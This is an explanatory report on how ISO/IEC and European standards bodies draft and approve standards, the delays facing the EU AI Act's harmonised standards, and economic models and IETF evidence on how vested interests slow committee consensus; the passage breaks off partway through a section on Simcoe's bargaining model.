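# Trading consensus for speed when writing AI safety standards

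## How does a draft become a standard, and why do AI standards face legal deadlines?

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements, test methods or working procedures for many organisations to share, such as the dimensions of a shipping container or the way to test a bicycle helmet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards for worldwide use, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write them for Europe. The members of ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in the United Kingdom. These members approve a standard only after several rounds of comment and voting, and the procedure usually takes years.

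For many standards, the wait is only a nuisance. It is a bigger problem for the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, which relies on standards to turn broad legal requirements into things an engineer can check. The Act fixed the dates on which those requirements would start to apply, but the standards are late. Standards bodies can save time by shortening or skipping some stages, though the drawbacks depend on what each stage does.

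### The stages

Since 5 October 2026, ISO and IEC have worked under a single rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which replaced an older text and its three supplements. The European counterpart is CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). CEN and CENELEC shortened some of its periods in the last quarter of 2026. The table uses the new lengths, taken from the working instructions in CEN's *Formal Vote* and from CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*. "Participating members" are the national bodies that have committed to work and vote in a given ISO or IEC committee.

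| Stage | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week ballot, or 8 if the chair so decides; two-thirds of participating members voting, and four or five of them must name experts | 4-week ballot, exceptionally up to 8; weighted majority, and five members must commit to take part |
| Drafting | No fixed length; ends with consensus in the working group | Committee sets the length for each project |
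| Committee comments | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft; no vote, the chair judges consensus | No separate comment period; the chair judges consensus before the enquiry |
| Enquiry | 12-week ballot; two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, at most a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot, or 16 at a member's request; weighted majority |
| Final vote | 6-week ballot; same majorities as the enquiry | 4-week ballot, the "formal vote"; weighted majority |
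| Publication | Within 6 weeks | Ratification one month after a positive result, then publication |

At ISO or IEC, a proposal passes the first ballot only if members support it and are willing to help write it. The experts then form a working group and write until they agree on a working draft, however long that takes.

The draft then goes to the national bodies in the committee. ISO/IEC treat this committee stage as the main occasion for national comments, and errors and disagreements should come out here, while the text is still easy to change. The committee must respond to every comment, and it can circulate revised drafts until the chair judges that there is consensus or the committee gives up. The chair may skip the stage after consulting the experts, but not where this could damage consensus or quality. Until October 2026, skipping it required a committee decision (ISO, 2026).

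At the enquiry stage, the draft goes to every national body, including those with nobody on the committee, and through them to outsiders. In Europe this stage is called the public enquiry. Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)* describes one country's process: the national body publishes the draft, anybody may comment within six weeks, and a national "mirror committee" discusses the comments and decides which ones to forward.

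If the draft passes the enquiry and the committee makes no technical changes afterwards, ISO and IEC publish it without another ballot. If the committee does make technical changes, national bodies vote again, yes or no, and only editorial errors in the text can be corrected. Further comments are held for the next edition.

When only participating members vote, the double threshold in these ballots means that a draft needs three-quarters of the vote to pass. If 14 members vote in favour and 6 against, for example, the 70 percent in favour clears the two-thirds test, but the draft fails because more than a quarter voted against it. The count excludes abstentions and votes against that lack technical comments, so a country must submit such comments with its vote to help block a draft.

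A project now lapses automatically if it has not reached the final vote within 36 months, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to 12 months. The minimum comment period and the enquiry take up 20 of those roughly 156 weeks, and most of the rest goes on writing, meeting and answering comments. In ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a long-time member of the ISO/IEC information security committee expects some standards to be less polished as a result, and points out that a national body which dislikes a project could now try to delay it until it lapses. This is one person's self-described jaundiced opinion, from before the rules took effect, but the deadline clearly gives opponents of a project a reason to delay it.

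Documents that already exist can take a shorter route. ISO and IEC long had a fast track that skipped committee drafting and put them to a late-stage ballot. The 2026 rules replace it with a single "adoption process" for outside documents that fill a recognised gap.

### What is different in Europe

CEN and CENELEC used to allow 34 weeks for drafting and another 34 for dealing with enquiry comments. Under CEN's *Flexible standards development process (for EN only)* (2021), each committee sets both periods itself, up to a maximum. CEN's *Drafting of European Standards up to Enquiry stage* lets the committee revise its plan once and then ask for another 39 weeks. The same instructions strongly recommend, but do not require, that the working group show the full committee at least one working draft for information. The European enquiry therefore has to catch some of the errors that ISO and IEC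 expect to catch at the committee stage.

Some of the time goes to editing and translation, which involve no debate. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar for Standards Drafters* (2026) still listed five weeks of editing and eight of translation before the enquiry, and five weeks of each before the formal vote. Since the changes in late 2026, translation of the enquiry draft overlaps with a four-week period in which national bodies prepare their consultations and with the first weeks of the enquiry. Translation of the final draft runs alongside the formal vote.

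CEN and CENELEC define the weighted majority differently. In CEN, a draft passes if at least 55 percent of the votes are in favour and the countries casting them have at least 65 percent of the population of all voting countries. Countries with a little over 35 percent of that population can therefore block a draft that most members want. CENELEC assigns each country a voting weight and requires a simple majority of members and 71 percent of the weighted votes.

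For standards that the European Commission has requested, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all members and once for members from the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Since July 2023, EU legislation has reserved these decisions for the EEA members (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a yes from the EEA members is enough. If they vote no and the full membership votes yes, the technical board looks for agreement, and if there is none, the EEA members decide. The United Kingdom's BSI can therefore vote on an AI Act standard, but its vote cannot override the EEA members' decision.

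An approved European standard also binds members more tightly than an ISO or IEC standard, which members can choose whether to adopt nationally. All EEA members, including those that voted against the European standard, must publish it as their own national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

CEN's formal vote is mainly a check on what the committee did after the enquiry. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a member that voted yes at the enquiry should oppose the final text only if the draft has changed substantially since then or has failed a legal assessment. A member that voted no may keep opposing it if the committee rejected its comments or fundamentally changed the text. The formal vote also gives three organisations, representing consumers, the environment and trade unions, a last chance to submit a formal opinion.

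If the committee makes no technical changes after the enquiry, there is less to check, and the European rules, like those of ISO and IEC, allow the draft to skip the second ballot and go straight to publication. From early 2027 this will be the default. CEN therefore says that a member should vote yes at the enquiry only if it could accept the draft with none of its own technical comments adopted, since there may be no second ballot.

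### What consensus means

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the standard. The definition also requires the committee to try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

Unanimity, which CEN defines as the absence of negative votes, is stricter than consensus. One objector is enough to prevent unanimity, but not necessarily consensus. A majority vote depends only on the number of objectors, while consensus also depends on who they are and what they object to. Suppose 20 delegations are writing a standard for software that sorts job applications. If one delegation keeps objecting to the wording of a definition, the chair can record the objection and move on. If three delegations support the trade unions' objection to how the draft measures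 discrimination, and maintain it to the end, the committee may well lack consensus, although 17 of 20 would win almost any vote.

The committee's leadership judges whether a draft has consensus. At ISO and IEC, the leadership decides which interests count as important and whether their opposition is sustained. It must try in good faith to resolve such opposition but need not succeed, and ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is not a right of veto. Objectors can appeal. If consensus is in doubt, the committee can vote, with a threshold of two-thirds at ISO and IEC and a majority at CEN and CENELEC.

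ISO/IEC add that sustained opposition does not affect the enquiry and final ballots, where only the votes count. If a shortcut skips a round of comments in committee, objectors lose a chance to change the text, while skipping a ballot removes a count of national positions.

### How a standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. Unlike most standards, it has a particular legal status, which it gains in steps.

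The Commission first adopts a standardisation request, a legal act that asks one or more of the European standards bodies to write standards by a set date. The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC vote on whether to accept it. A committee then writes the draft. For the AI Act, this is JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC run jointly. Consultants check the draft against the legal requirements and the request, in principle before the formal vote. A draft can still proceed after a negative assessment, but CEN accepts the assessment as a reason to vote no, since members would otherwise risk approving a standard that the Commission never recognises.

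A standard published by CEN or CENELEC carries a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Anyone who follows the standard is then assumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. For example, a company selling CV-sorting software could follow a cited standard on data quality and be presumed to meet the Act's data requirements, and an authority that disagreed would have to show why. The standard is still voluntary, but a company that meets the requirements in some other way has to make the case itself.

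The AI Act standards cover high-risk AI systems, the uses that the Act regulates most strictly short of banning them. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as exam scoring, credit scoring, CV sorting, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. Like product-safety standards, these standards deal with how a provider should manage a particular system's risks, test it and document it. They don't cover the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind the leading chatbots, which have separate obligations under the Act. Experience with other product standards is therefore a fair guide to the AI Act standards, but a much weaker guide to writing safety standards for frontier models.

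### A fixed date and an open-ended process

Speakers at a European Parliament hearing in March 2026 said the process takes an average of eight years. In response, CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* cited the Commission's own evaluation, which put the figure at 6.1 years for harmonised standards in 2024. The request took 1.7 years. Drafting then took 3.1 years for standards that began in Europe and 4.4 years for those based on ISO or IEC work. The steps from finished standard to citation took another 1.2 years.

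European standards with no link to a law took only 2.6 or 2.7 years to draft, and CEN-CENELEC attribute the longer time for standards that support a law mainly to the extra legal checks. That explanation suits them because it places much of the delay on the Commission's side. The checks surely add time, but standards that support a law may also deal with more contentious subjects, and companies have more reason to fight over a text that will decide how they prove compliance. The averages don't show how much each of these causes contributes.

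The AI Act's timetable was tight from the start. The Commission adopted its request for AI standards in May 2023, a little over three years before most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026. The EU has since postponed that date. At the 2024 averages, drafting and citation take 4.3 years even for a standard that begins in Europe, so a project moving at average speed would have missed the original deadline by about a year.

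A standards committee can't guarantee that it will meet a legal deadline, because it finishes only when the important objections have stopped, and nobody can schedule that. It sets the target dates in its work plan and can move them within limits. The new 36-month rule at ISO and IEC only cancels late projects, which doesn't help a legislator who needs the standard. A legal deadline stays fixed unless the legislator changes it. If the deadline arrives before the standard, companies must meet broadly worded requirements without a presumption of conformity, and the Commission may write its own common specifications.

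The pressure therefore falls on the standards bodies, and specifically on the steps that a board can decide to shorten. Nobody can order a working group to agree by a set date, but a technical board can change or waive the ballot period set in the rulebook, as the boards of CEN and CENELEC did for the late AI standards in October 2025.

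## Why does seeking consensus cause delay, and when is it better to cut it short?

A working group spends much of its time on necessary technical work, such as writing clauses, trying out test methods and correcting mistakes. But a committee can also stall when choosing between two finished proposals, either of which would do. Economists treat this delay as a war of attrition, a contest in which waiting hurts both sides but both hold out until one concedes.

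*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compared a committee, whose members negotiate before anyone commits to a design, with a market in which one firm commits and hopes that others follow. The committee was slower but more likely to get everybody onto the same design, and it did better overall even after accounting for the value of speed. Everybody in that model knew how good each proposal was, so nobody learned anything from the delay. In *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996), each side had private knowledge of its own proposal. Delay could then help to pick the better proposal, though Farrell found that it could still be excessive.

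The model below comes from Farrell and Simcoe's working paper *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (2009), later published in the *RAND Journal of Economics* (2012). They designed it for compatibility standards, which let one firm's products work with another's. It fits safety standards less well, but it is the clearest account of what a committee gains by waiting.

### The contest

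Suppose two companies sit on a committee that must choose one method of testing CV-sorting software for errors. Each company sponsors its own method and knows how good it is, but not how good its rival's is. The committee adopts a method when one company concedes.

Call the quality of the adopted method q. The company that sponsored it gets Wq and the other gets Lq, so both benefit from a better method. W is larger than L, perhaps because the winner's product already passes its own test while the loser has to redesign. In the cases Farrell and Simcoe had in mind, the advantage came from a lead in development, an installed base of customers or, increasingly, patents. They measure vested interest as

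v = (W − L) / L

The parameter v is how much more a company gains if the committee adopts its proposal rather than an equally good one from its rival. At v = 0.25, it gains a quarter more, so a company that knew the quality of its rival's proposal would concede whenever that proposal was more than 1.25 times as good as its own.

Neither company gets anything until they agree, and both discount the future at a rate r per year. They can't compromise, and neither can pay the other to give way. Standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because they worry about competition law, and Farrell and Simcoe add that payments could attract weak proposals from firms hoping to be paid to withdraw them.

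Delay screens out the weaker proposal. A company that wins gets a share of its own proposal's quality, while one that concedes gets a share of its rival's. The company with the better proposal therefore gains more by holding out, so it waits longer and wins.

### How long each side holds out

The exact waiting time follows from comparing what a company loses and gains by holding out a moment longer. A company that is about to concede with a proposal of quality q knows that its rival's proposal is at least as good, because a rival with a worse one would have conceded already. If G(q) is the average quality of all proposals at least as good as q, the company expects to get L × G(q) by conceding now. If it waits for a short time dt, it loses the interest on that sum, r × L × G(q) × dt.

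The benefit is the chance that the rival concedes first. A rival that concedes at that very moment must also have a quality of about q, so winning brings Wq instead of Lq, a gain of (W − L)q. The chance of this is h(q) × dq, where dq is the small range of qualities whose sponsors give up during the interval and h(q) is the probability density of a rival's quality at q, given that it is at least q. The company should concede when cost and benefit are equal:

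r × L × G(q) × dt = h(q) × (W − L) × q × dq

To turn this into a waiting time, define K(q) as G(q) multiplied by the share of proposals that are at least as good as q. At the lowest possible quality K is simply the average quality of all proposals, and it falls to zero at the top. With natural logarithms, adding up the short intervals gives

t(q) = (v / r) × [log(average quality) − log K(q)]

The sponsor of the worst possible proposal concedes at once, and sponsors of better proposals hold out longer because K falls as q rises. The waiting time is also proportional to vested interest, v. When v is zero, there is no delay, because neither company minds losing to a better proposal. Doubling v doubles every wait without improving the choice, since the better proposal would have won anyway.

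If the discount rate r doubles, every wait halves, but each month of waiting hurts the companies twice as much, so they end up exactly as well off as before. A legislator who makes delay more painful for committee members will therefore get a standard sooner without making the members better off. People outside the committee do gain, because their own losses from each month of delay haven't changed.

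Contests last longer when there are more proposals, even though no individual sponsor waits longer. Farrell and Simcoe show that each sponsor can follow the same formula for how long to wait in a larger committee, where the contest ends only when the sponsor of the second-best proposal gives up.

In the model, meeting more often doesn't reduce the delay, because the companies are already in permanent session and each is waiting to see whether the other will give up. Farrell and Simcoe cite a real example from the IEC's annual report for 1994. The IEC had cut the time for approval and publication by 60 percent, but drafting and technical development took about as long as before. Shorter ballots can save voting time, but they don't end a contest in the working group any sooner.

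### An example

Suppose each proposal's quality is equally likely to take any value from 1 to 2, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. Choosing between two proposals at random would give an average quality of 1.5. Always identifying the better one without delay would give an average of 1.67. Screening can therefore add at most 0.17, and waiting offsets some of that gain.

At v = 0.25, a company whose proposal has a quality of 1.2 concedes after about five months, one with 1.5 after 16 months and one with 1.8 after nearly three and a half years. The contest lasts a year on average with two proposals and about 20 months with three. The table gives the average quality of the adopted proposal, discounted for the time it took to choose it.

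| Vested interest (v) | Average length of contest | Value if the contest runs | Value of an immediate random choice | Value of a random choice at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 year | 1.51 | 1.50 | 1.54 (after nine months) |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.50 (at once) |
| 1 | 4 years | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.50 (at once) |

At v = 0.25 the contest is barely better than choosing a proposal by coin toss on the first day, and above about 0.26 it is worse. The waste is greatest when both proposals are good. If a proposal of quality 1.8 competes with one of 1.9, the better one wins after nearly three and a half years, when it is worth only 1.35 in today's terms. Adopting either on the first day would have been much better, and if the two companies had known each other's quality, even the eventual winner might have preferred a coin toss.

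The numbers depend heavily on how much the proposals vary in quality. If quality ranges from useless to excellent, rather than from 1 to 2, screening gains far more and a committee could sensibly tolerate a longer contest.

### When a neutral party should step in

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral party who doesn't know which proposal is better but can end the contest at any time by choosing one at random. Their examples are a government agency that will decide by a certain date if the industry hasn't, a neutral committee member with the deciding vote, and a customer large enough to settle the matter by what it buys.

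The neutral party has a reason to wait at first. Weak proposals drop out early, so if nobody has conceded after some months, both remaining proposals are probably good and a random choice between them is a better bet than it was at the start. Waiting is worthwhile as long as this average quality grows faster than the discount rate. From the formula for t(q), it grows at a yearly rate of r × (G(q) − q) / (vq), where q is the lowest quality still in the contest. The growth exceeds r when

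G(q) > (1 + v)q

At the start of the example, q is 1 and G(q) is 1.5. If v is 0.25, the expected quality of a random choice grows by 20 percent a year, faster than the 10 percent discount rate, so waiting is better. If v is 0.5, it grows by exactly 10 percent at first and then more slowly, so waiting is never better. If v is 1, it grows by only 5 percent. Stronger vested interest makes weak proposals drop out more slowly, so the neutral party should step in sooner.

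At v = 0.25, the growth falls to 10 percent after nine months, when all proposals below 1.33 have dropped out. By then one side has conceded in five cases out of nine. In the other four the neutral party chooses at random, so the committee ends up with the better proposal about 78 percent of the time. Stopping then raises the average value from 1.51 to 1.54, because the random choices are between two fairly good proposals and would have taken longest to resolve.

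Knowing that a coin toss is coming in month nine doesn't change when the companies concede. A company with a weak proposal could hold out in month eight for an even chance of winning, but by then it would rather lose. If its rival is still holding out after eight months, the rival's proposal is probably much better, and a quarter more of a poor method is worth less than the ordinary share of a good one. A company with a quality of 1.2 would get 1.5 L by winning, but by the ninth month it would expect about 1.67 L by losing, so it concedes when it would have conceded anyway. A company with a quality above 1.33 would rather win, but it wouldn't have conceded before the ninth month even without the coin toss.

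The company with a quality of exactly 1.33 is indifferent because Wq = L × G(q) at that quality. Since W/L is 1 + v, this is the same equation that determines when the neutral party should stop waiting. The result holds only if the coin toss comes at this best moment. If the companies expect a later toss, concessions stop for a while beforehand, because the remaining companies prefer to take their chances. If they expect an earlier one, several types of company concede together on the day. The neutral party would then be tempted to allow a little more time, so the companies have reason to doubt that it will keep to the early date.

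A standards body would find it awkward to announce a coin toss, and members might ignore a standard chosen that way. Farrell and Simcoe also worry that a formal lottery would encourage firms to submit poor proposals. They suggest giving neutral members enough votes to break a deadlock. ISO and IEC's two-thirds majorities could work this way, provided the members with the deciding votes have no favourite. But Farrell and Simcoe warn that users, consumer groups and other supposedly neutral members may have interests of their own.

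A chair applying the rule would also have to estimate how strong the vested interests are and how much the proposals differ in quality. The companies have a strong incentive to understate their own interests and exaggerate the differences in quality. The exact timing in the model is therefore less useful than the general advice, which is to let the sides argue for a while when they have little to gain from winning and to decide quickly when they have a lot to gain.

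### Why deadlines are harder than they look

A deadline works like the neutral party only if something definite happens when it arrives. Farrell and Simcoe considered a deadline at which the project ends and everybody gets nothing. They point out that if the companies can't commit to that outcome, they can start again using what they learned from the failed attempt, so the deadline puts little pressure on them. The 36-month limit at ISO and IEC has this weakness if the members can propose a cancelled project again. So does a date in a law if the legislator postpones it when the standard is late, as the EU did with the AI Act. By contrast, the Commission can write its own common specifications, which is at least a threat that somebody else will decide.

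*Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) studies negotiations with a deadline, after which a coin toss decides. Its first example is the adoption of a standard. In the model, two sides each sponsor a proposal that is either good or poor. At most one proposal is good, and each side knows only the quality of its own. The sponsor of a good proposal never gives way. The sponsor of a poor proposal would rather adopt the other side's if that one is good, but prefers its own if both are poor.

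The sponsor of a poor proposal fights harder if it thinks the rival's proposal is probably poor too. Suppose that a good proposal is worth 1 more to everybody than a poor one, and that a sponsor gains an extra 0.25 if its own proposal is adopted. The sponsor of a poor proposal will then concede at once unless it thinks there is more than a 75 percent chance that the rival's proposal is poor. Above 75 percent, it holds out for a time. The longer the rival also holds out, the less sure the sponsor becomes that the rival's proposal is poor, and the more willing it becomes to concede.

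If the sponsors of poor proposals are doubtful enough as the deadline nears, they stall and then give way at the last moment, so extending the deadline only prolongs the wait. If they are still confident, they hold out to the end and the coin toss decides. An extension then helps, because it gives the sponsor of a good proposal more time to prevail. An observer who sees two sides refusing to move shortly before a deadline can't easily tell which of these is happening, and so can't easily tell whether to extend it.

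Damiano and colleagues find that an immediate deadline is best when the sponsors of poor proposals are fairly ready to concede anyway, or when they are so confident that waiting for them to change their minds isn't worth the delay. In between, the best deadline is the shortest one that gets the sponsor of a poor proposal to concede by the end. If debate is allowed but the deadline is too short, these sponsors wait it out, and everyone bears the delay without learning anything. A slightly shortened debate can therefore be worse for a committee than either a full one or none.

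A later paper, *Optimal delay in committees* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2021), studies committees that can impose only a limited delay after each disagreement. Repeated delays can still improve the decision, but the best scheme doesn't impose the longest possible delay every time. Under that scheme, members alternate between conceding as much as they can and not conceding at all.

Waiting can also reveal information that makes agreement harder. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models two factions that must both approve a project that will benefit only one of them, and neither yet knows which. They can agree as long as each has a good enough chance of benefiting. Once they learn which faction will benefit, the other blocks the project for good. The factions tend to wait too long, and a deadline often leaves them better off. AI companies that don't yet know whose products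 will fail a proposed test are in a similar position. They might accept a test this year that some would fight once the first results were out.

Farrell and Simcoe make a related case for starting before vested interests have grown, but they include a drawback that Ginzburg's model leaves out. Nobody knows much about the quality of an early proposal, so adopting it is closer to choosing at random. They mention the internet's original addressing system, which didn't allow for enough addresses. A committee that settles on a test for AI systems before anyone has much experience with it runs a similar risk.

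### Do sponsors still try to improve their proposals?

Farrell and Simcoe find that cutting the contest short rewards companies for improving their proposals, even though it gives a company with a poor proposal a better chance of winning. They ask how much a company gains from a small improvement in its own proposal that the rival can't see.

The company benefits from such an improvement only if its proposal wins, and it then gains W for each unit of quality. A company certain to set the standard therefore has an incentive of W, while its rivals have none. An immediate coin toss gives each side an incentive of half of W. Each side also wins the contest half the time on average, but the reward arrives later and so is worth less. In the example with v = 0.25, the incentive is 0.46 W if the contest runs, 0.48 W with a coin toss after nine months and 0.50 W with an immediate one. At v = 1, the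 incentive is only 0.36 W if the contest runs.

A better proposal does win the contest more often, which makes the result look odd, but it wins because its sponsor waits longer. A company can wait longer without improving its proposal, so a small improvement doesn't let it win any contest it couldn't have won by waiting.

Farrell and Simcoe conclude that the contest gives companies too much reason to improve weak proposals and too little reason to improve strong ones. If a company improves a proposal that would lose anyway, it mainly concedes later, and everybody waits longer. If it improves a very good proposal, its rival benefits too, but the company doesn't take that benefit into account.

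They suggest reducing vested interest directly, for example by requiring firms to disclose their patents and license them on reasonable terms. This shortens the contest without damaging the screening. It can raise or lower the incentive to innovate, because the winner gets a smaller reward but gets it sooner. When vested interest is strong, the shorter wait can matter more than the smaller reward.

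But this comparison assumes that the two companies are already on the committee with serious proposals. If anyone could enter a coin toss with a hastily written proposal, the average quality of the entries would fall, which is the danger Farrell and Simcoe raise about formal lotteries. A body that plans to decide quickly therefore needs a way to check proposals before it accepts them as candidates.

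### Does every party want a standard?

Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI safety standards, perhaps most of all the assumption that both companies would rather have either proposal than nothing. That makes sense for plugs and file formats, where firms can't sell much until they agree. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the late standards as a key factor in delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a company that finds those requirements expensive gains from every postponement.

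In the example, a company with the weakest proposal expects to get 1.5 L if it concedes, so at a discount rate of 10 percent it loses about 0.15 L by waiting a year. If a year without the legal requirements is worth half that to each company, the net loss from waiting is halved and the first concessions come at half the pace. If it is worth the full 0.15 L, a company with the weakest proposal has no reason to concede. Holding out would then reveal more about how much a company dislikes the rules than about the quality of its proposal.

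The pressure on companies to finish a standard depends on what they expect the legislator to do. If the requirements will apply on a fixed date whether or not the standard is ready, most companies that sell high-risk systems should want one, because following it gives them a presumption of conformity. If they expect a postponement, that pressure disappears. A single postponement can lead companies to expect another and so slow the work on later standards, even if the committee needed the extra time for the current one.

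A consumer group or trade union may also prefer no standard to a weak one, but for a more respectable reason. A weak standard would carry the same presumption, so it could protect a product that a court might otherwise find in breach of the Act. The group's objection might last as long as a stalling company's, and a chair who wants to speed things up has to tell the two apart.

### Can the sides compromise?

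Committees do compromise, and *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) models this as bargaining in which members can make concessions and keep improving their proposals. Some delay is useful in the model, even when nobody is hiding anything, because it gives members time to improve their proposals. But they delay longer than is useful unless concessions work as well as cash.

Committees often compromise by leaving the disputed point open. In *Four Paths to Compatibility* (2011), Farrell and Simcoe describe standards that contain options for individual vendors, or that fix only the parts of an interface on which everyone agrees. Their working paper gives the example of a committee that broke a deadlock over computer modems by putting both protocols into the standard. Engineers could then build converters between the two.

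*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) says the harmonised standards on accuracy for AI will probably do something similar, telling providers what procedure to follow but leaving hard choices, such as an acceptable error rate, to the providers and eventually the enforcement authorities. This is partly because AI systems have so many uses and scientists don't agree on thresholds for them.

Letting the provider choose the error rate may well avoid a long contest, and a single rate for exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery would make no sense anyway. But the provider is then choosing for people who had no say. If two modems follow different options in a standard, somebody may have to pay for a converter, but no converter can fix a badly chosen error rate.

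### What if the winner is only the most patient?

The better proposal wins the contest only if willingness to wait depends on quality. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that it can depend on other things, and cite earlier work suggesting that small firms are often more eager than large ones to have a standard, which would favour the large firms' proposals. Holding out also takes money. They quote one estimate that a medium to large company that uses standards spends $50,000 a year in staff time, travel and fees on each standards body it joins. That is trivial for a large AI developer but a serious expense for a charity or a company of ten people. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that JTC 21's members come largely from industry and that academics and civil society have limited involvement, often because they lack resources.

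*Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (Li, 2023) shows how such differences work in a similar case, where each player waits for someone else to pay for something they all want. Other things being equal, a more impatient player pays sooner. So does a player that the others believe wants the thing more, even if it doesn't, because the others wait for it to pay. Conceding on a standard is similar, since one side gives up its proposal so that everyone can have a standard. A start-up that can't sell to hospitals without a standard, and whose rivals know this, will probably give way whether or not its test method is better.

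Waiting may also fail to select the better proposal if both draw on the same research. A company that knows its own method is good then has reason to think its rival's is good too, which makes conceding more attractive. Farrell and Simcoe show that screening can still work if the correlation between the proposals' quality is weak enough. If the correlation is perfect, the companies still wait, but the wait doesn't select for quality.

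The sponsors may also not know how good their proposals are. Engineers arguing about a radio protocol can measure its speed, but it is much harder to establish in advance how many discriminatory decisions a test for hiring software will catch. A company can sincerely insist on a method that doesn't work. In that situation, a few months of trials are likely to be more useful than a few months of holding out.

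### People who aren't in the room

Farrell and Simcoe measure success by what the participants get, but in an appendix they discuss how outsiders' interests might differ. Outsiders don't pay for the meetings. If they mainly want some standard and don't care much which, they will want the committee to hurry. If quality matters more to them than to the participants, they will want the committee to take longer.

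The second case seems more likely for a safety standard. Suppose the weakest proposal in the example protects the public no better than having no standard, so a standard of quality q is worth q − 1 to outsiders, and outsiders also discount the future at 10 percent. At v = 0.5, the companies do better with an immediate coin toss, which gives them 1.50, than with the contest, which gives them 1.38. Outsiders do better with the contest, which gives them an average of 0.54, against 0.50 from the coin toss. At v = 1, the four-year wait reduces the contest's value to outsiders to 0.46, so they too do better with the coin toss.

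So for some levels of vested interest between moderate and strong, the companies and the public disagree about whether to cut the process short. The figures depend on the assumption that the qualities that make a method good for the companies also protect the public. If the companies mostly judge a test by how cheap it is to pass, the contest will select for that, and the public gains nothing from waiting for its result.

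## Does conflict of interest really slow committees down?

In the models above, companies hold out longer when they have more to gain from winning. This is hard to test because the subjects companies fight over are often new and technically difficult, and those would take a committee longer anyway. Simcoe tried to separate these two causes of delay in a study of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body for the protocols computers use to exchange data over the internet.

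The early IETF consisted mainly of academic and government researchers. Businesses joined in large numbers when the internet opened to commerce in the 1990s, and the private-sector share of participants rose from about 50 percent in 1993 to over 80 percent by 2001. Some of these businesses were already rivals. Microsoft and AOL, for example, submitted rival proposals for instant messaging while competing in the same market. Over the same period, the average time to complete a standard rose from 490 days for those first drafted in 1993 to 1,002 days for those first drafted in 2001.

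### Suits, beards and a control group

IETF working groups do most of their work on public email lists. For each draft, Simcoe calculated what percentage of the organisations on the group's list during the previous year had commercial addresses, mostly ending in .com or .net. Simcoe called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A group with a high ratio is probably working on something close to a product, so its members have more to gain or lose from the result.

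The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents that it doesn't endorse. They go through the same publication process as standards, often in the same working group, but nobody has to comply with them, so Simcoe assumed that companies have no reason to hold them up. A slow chair or a backlog of reviews should delay both kinds of document, while a fight over whose technology becomes the standard should delay only the standards. The test is whether the gap in delay between the two widens as the commercial share rises.

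The archives for 1993 to 2003 contained 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, counting only drafts revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, 553 became unendorsed documents, and nearly all the rest expired. The standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595. The main estimate uses 773 standards and 393 unendorsed documents, leaving out the expired drafts and any that took more than five and a half years.

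### How much longer did standards take?

Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 11.5 days. The 30-point rise over the period therefore added about eight months.

These figures come from Simcoe's June 2010 manuscript. The abstract of Simcoe's published article (*American Economic Review*, 2012) gives the same conclusion without numbers. In a 2008 draft, Simcoe had estimated the effect at 5 to 8 days per point and seven months in all.

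Simcoe also made the comparison in several other ways. The first two columns below come from the manuscript, and the third is their sum, which shows how much the standards themselves slowed down.

| Comparison | Standards relative to unendorsed documents (days per point) | Unendorsed documents (days per point) | Standards themselves (days per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +7.8 | −3.3 | +4.5 |
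| Only documents with similar characteristics | +6.8 | −1.3 | +5.5 |
| Only documents from the same working group | +5.4 | +0.7 | +6.1 |
| Adjusted for drafts that changed category | +12.3 | −6.4 | +5.9 |
| Standards alone, no control group | n/a | n/a | +4.2 |

In the main estimate, unendorsed documents took less time as the commercial share rose, so the eight-month figure assumes that standards would also have sped up if nobody had been fighting over them. That may be right, but the speed-up disappears when Simcoe compares documents from the same working group. The estimates in the last column vary much less, from 4.2 to 6.1 days per point. That is four to six months over the whole period, which is the safer figure for how much longer standards took as the commercial share rose.

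The effect was largest for applications and data transport, where companies were bringing out new products, and smaller for routing, where the basic protocols already existed. It also grew over time. Simcoe also measured conflict by the number of patents the authors' employers held, but this had no clear effect on the gap between standards and unendorsed documents.

Standards with an academic or non-profit author took three to six months longer, again measured against unendorsed documents in most versions of the analysis. Simcoe's explanation is that these authors usually work on only one or two standards, so they can't offer a company support in another committee or a patent licence in return for its agreement. They may also be less willing to compromise. When standards are compared within the same working group, the estimate falls to about three months and is no longer statistically significant,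 so this result is less certain than the one for commercial participation.

### When is the delay excessive?

In Simcoe's bargaining model, unlike in the war of attrition, everyone can see how good each proposal is. In each round, every member pays the cost of taking part and may come up with a better design. The member with the best design then offers it to the rest, perhaps with a concession such as a cheap patent licence. If anyone refuses, another round begins.

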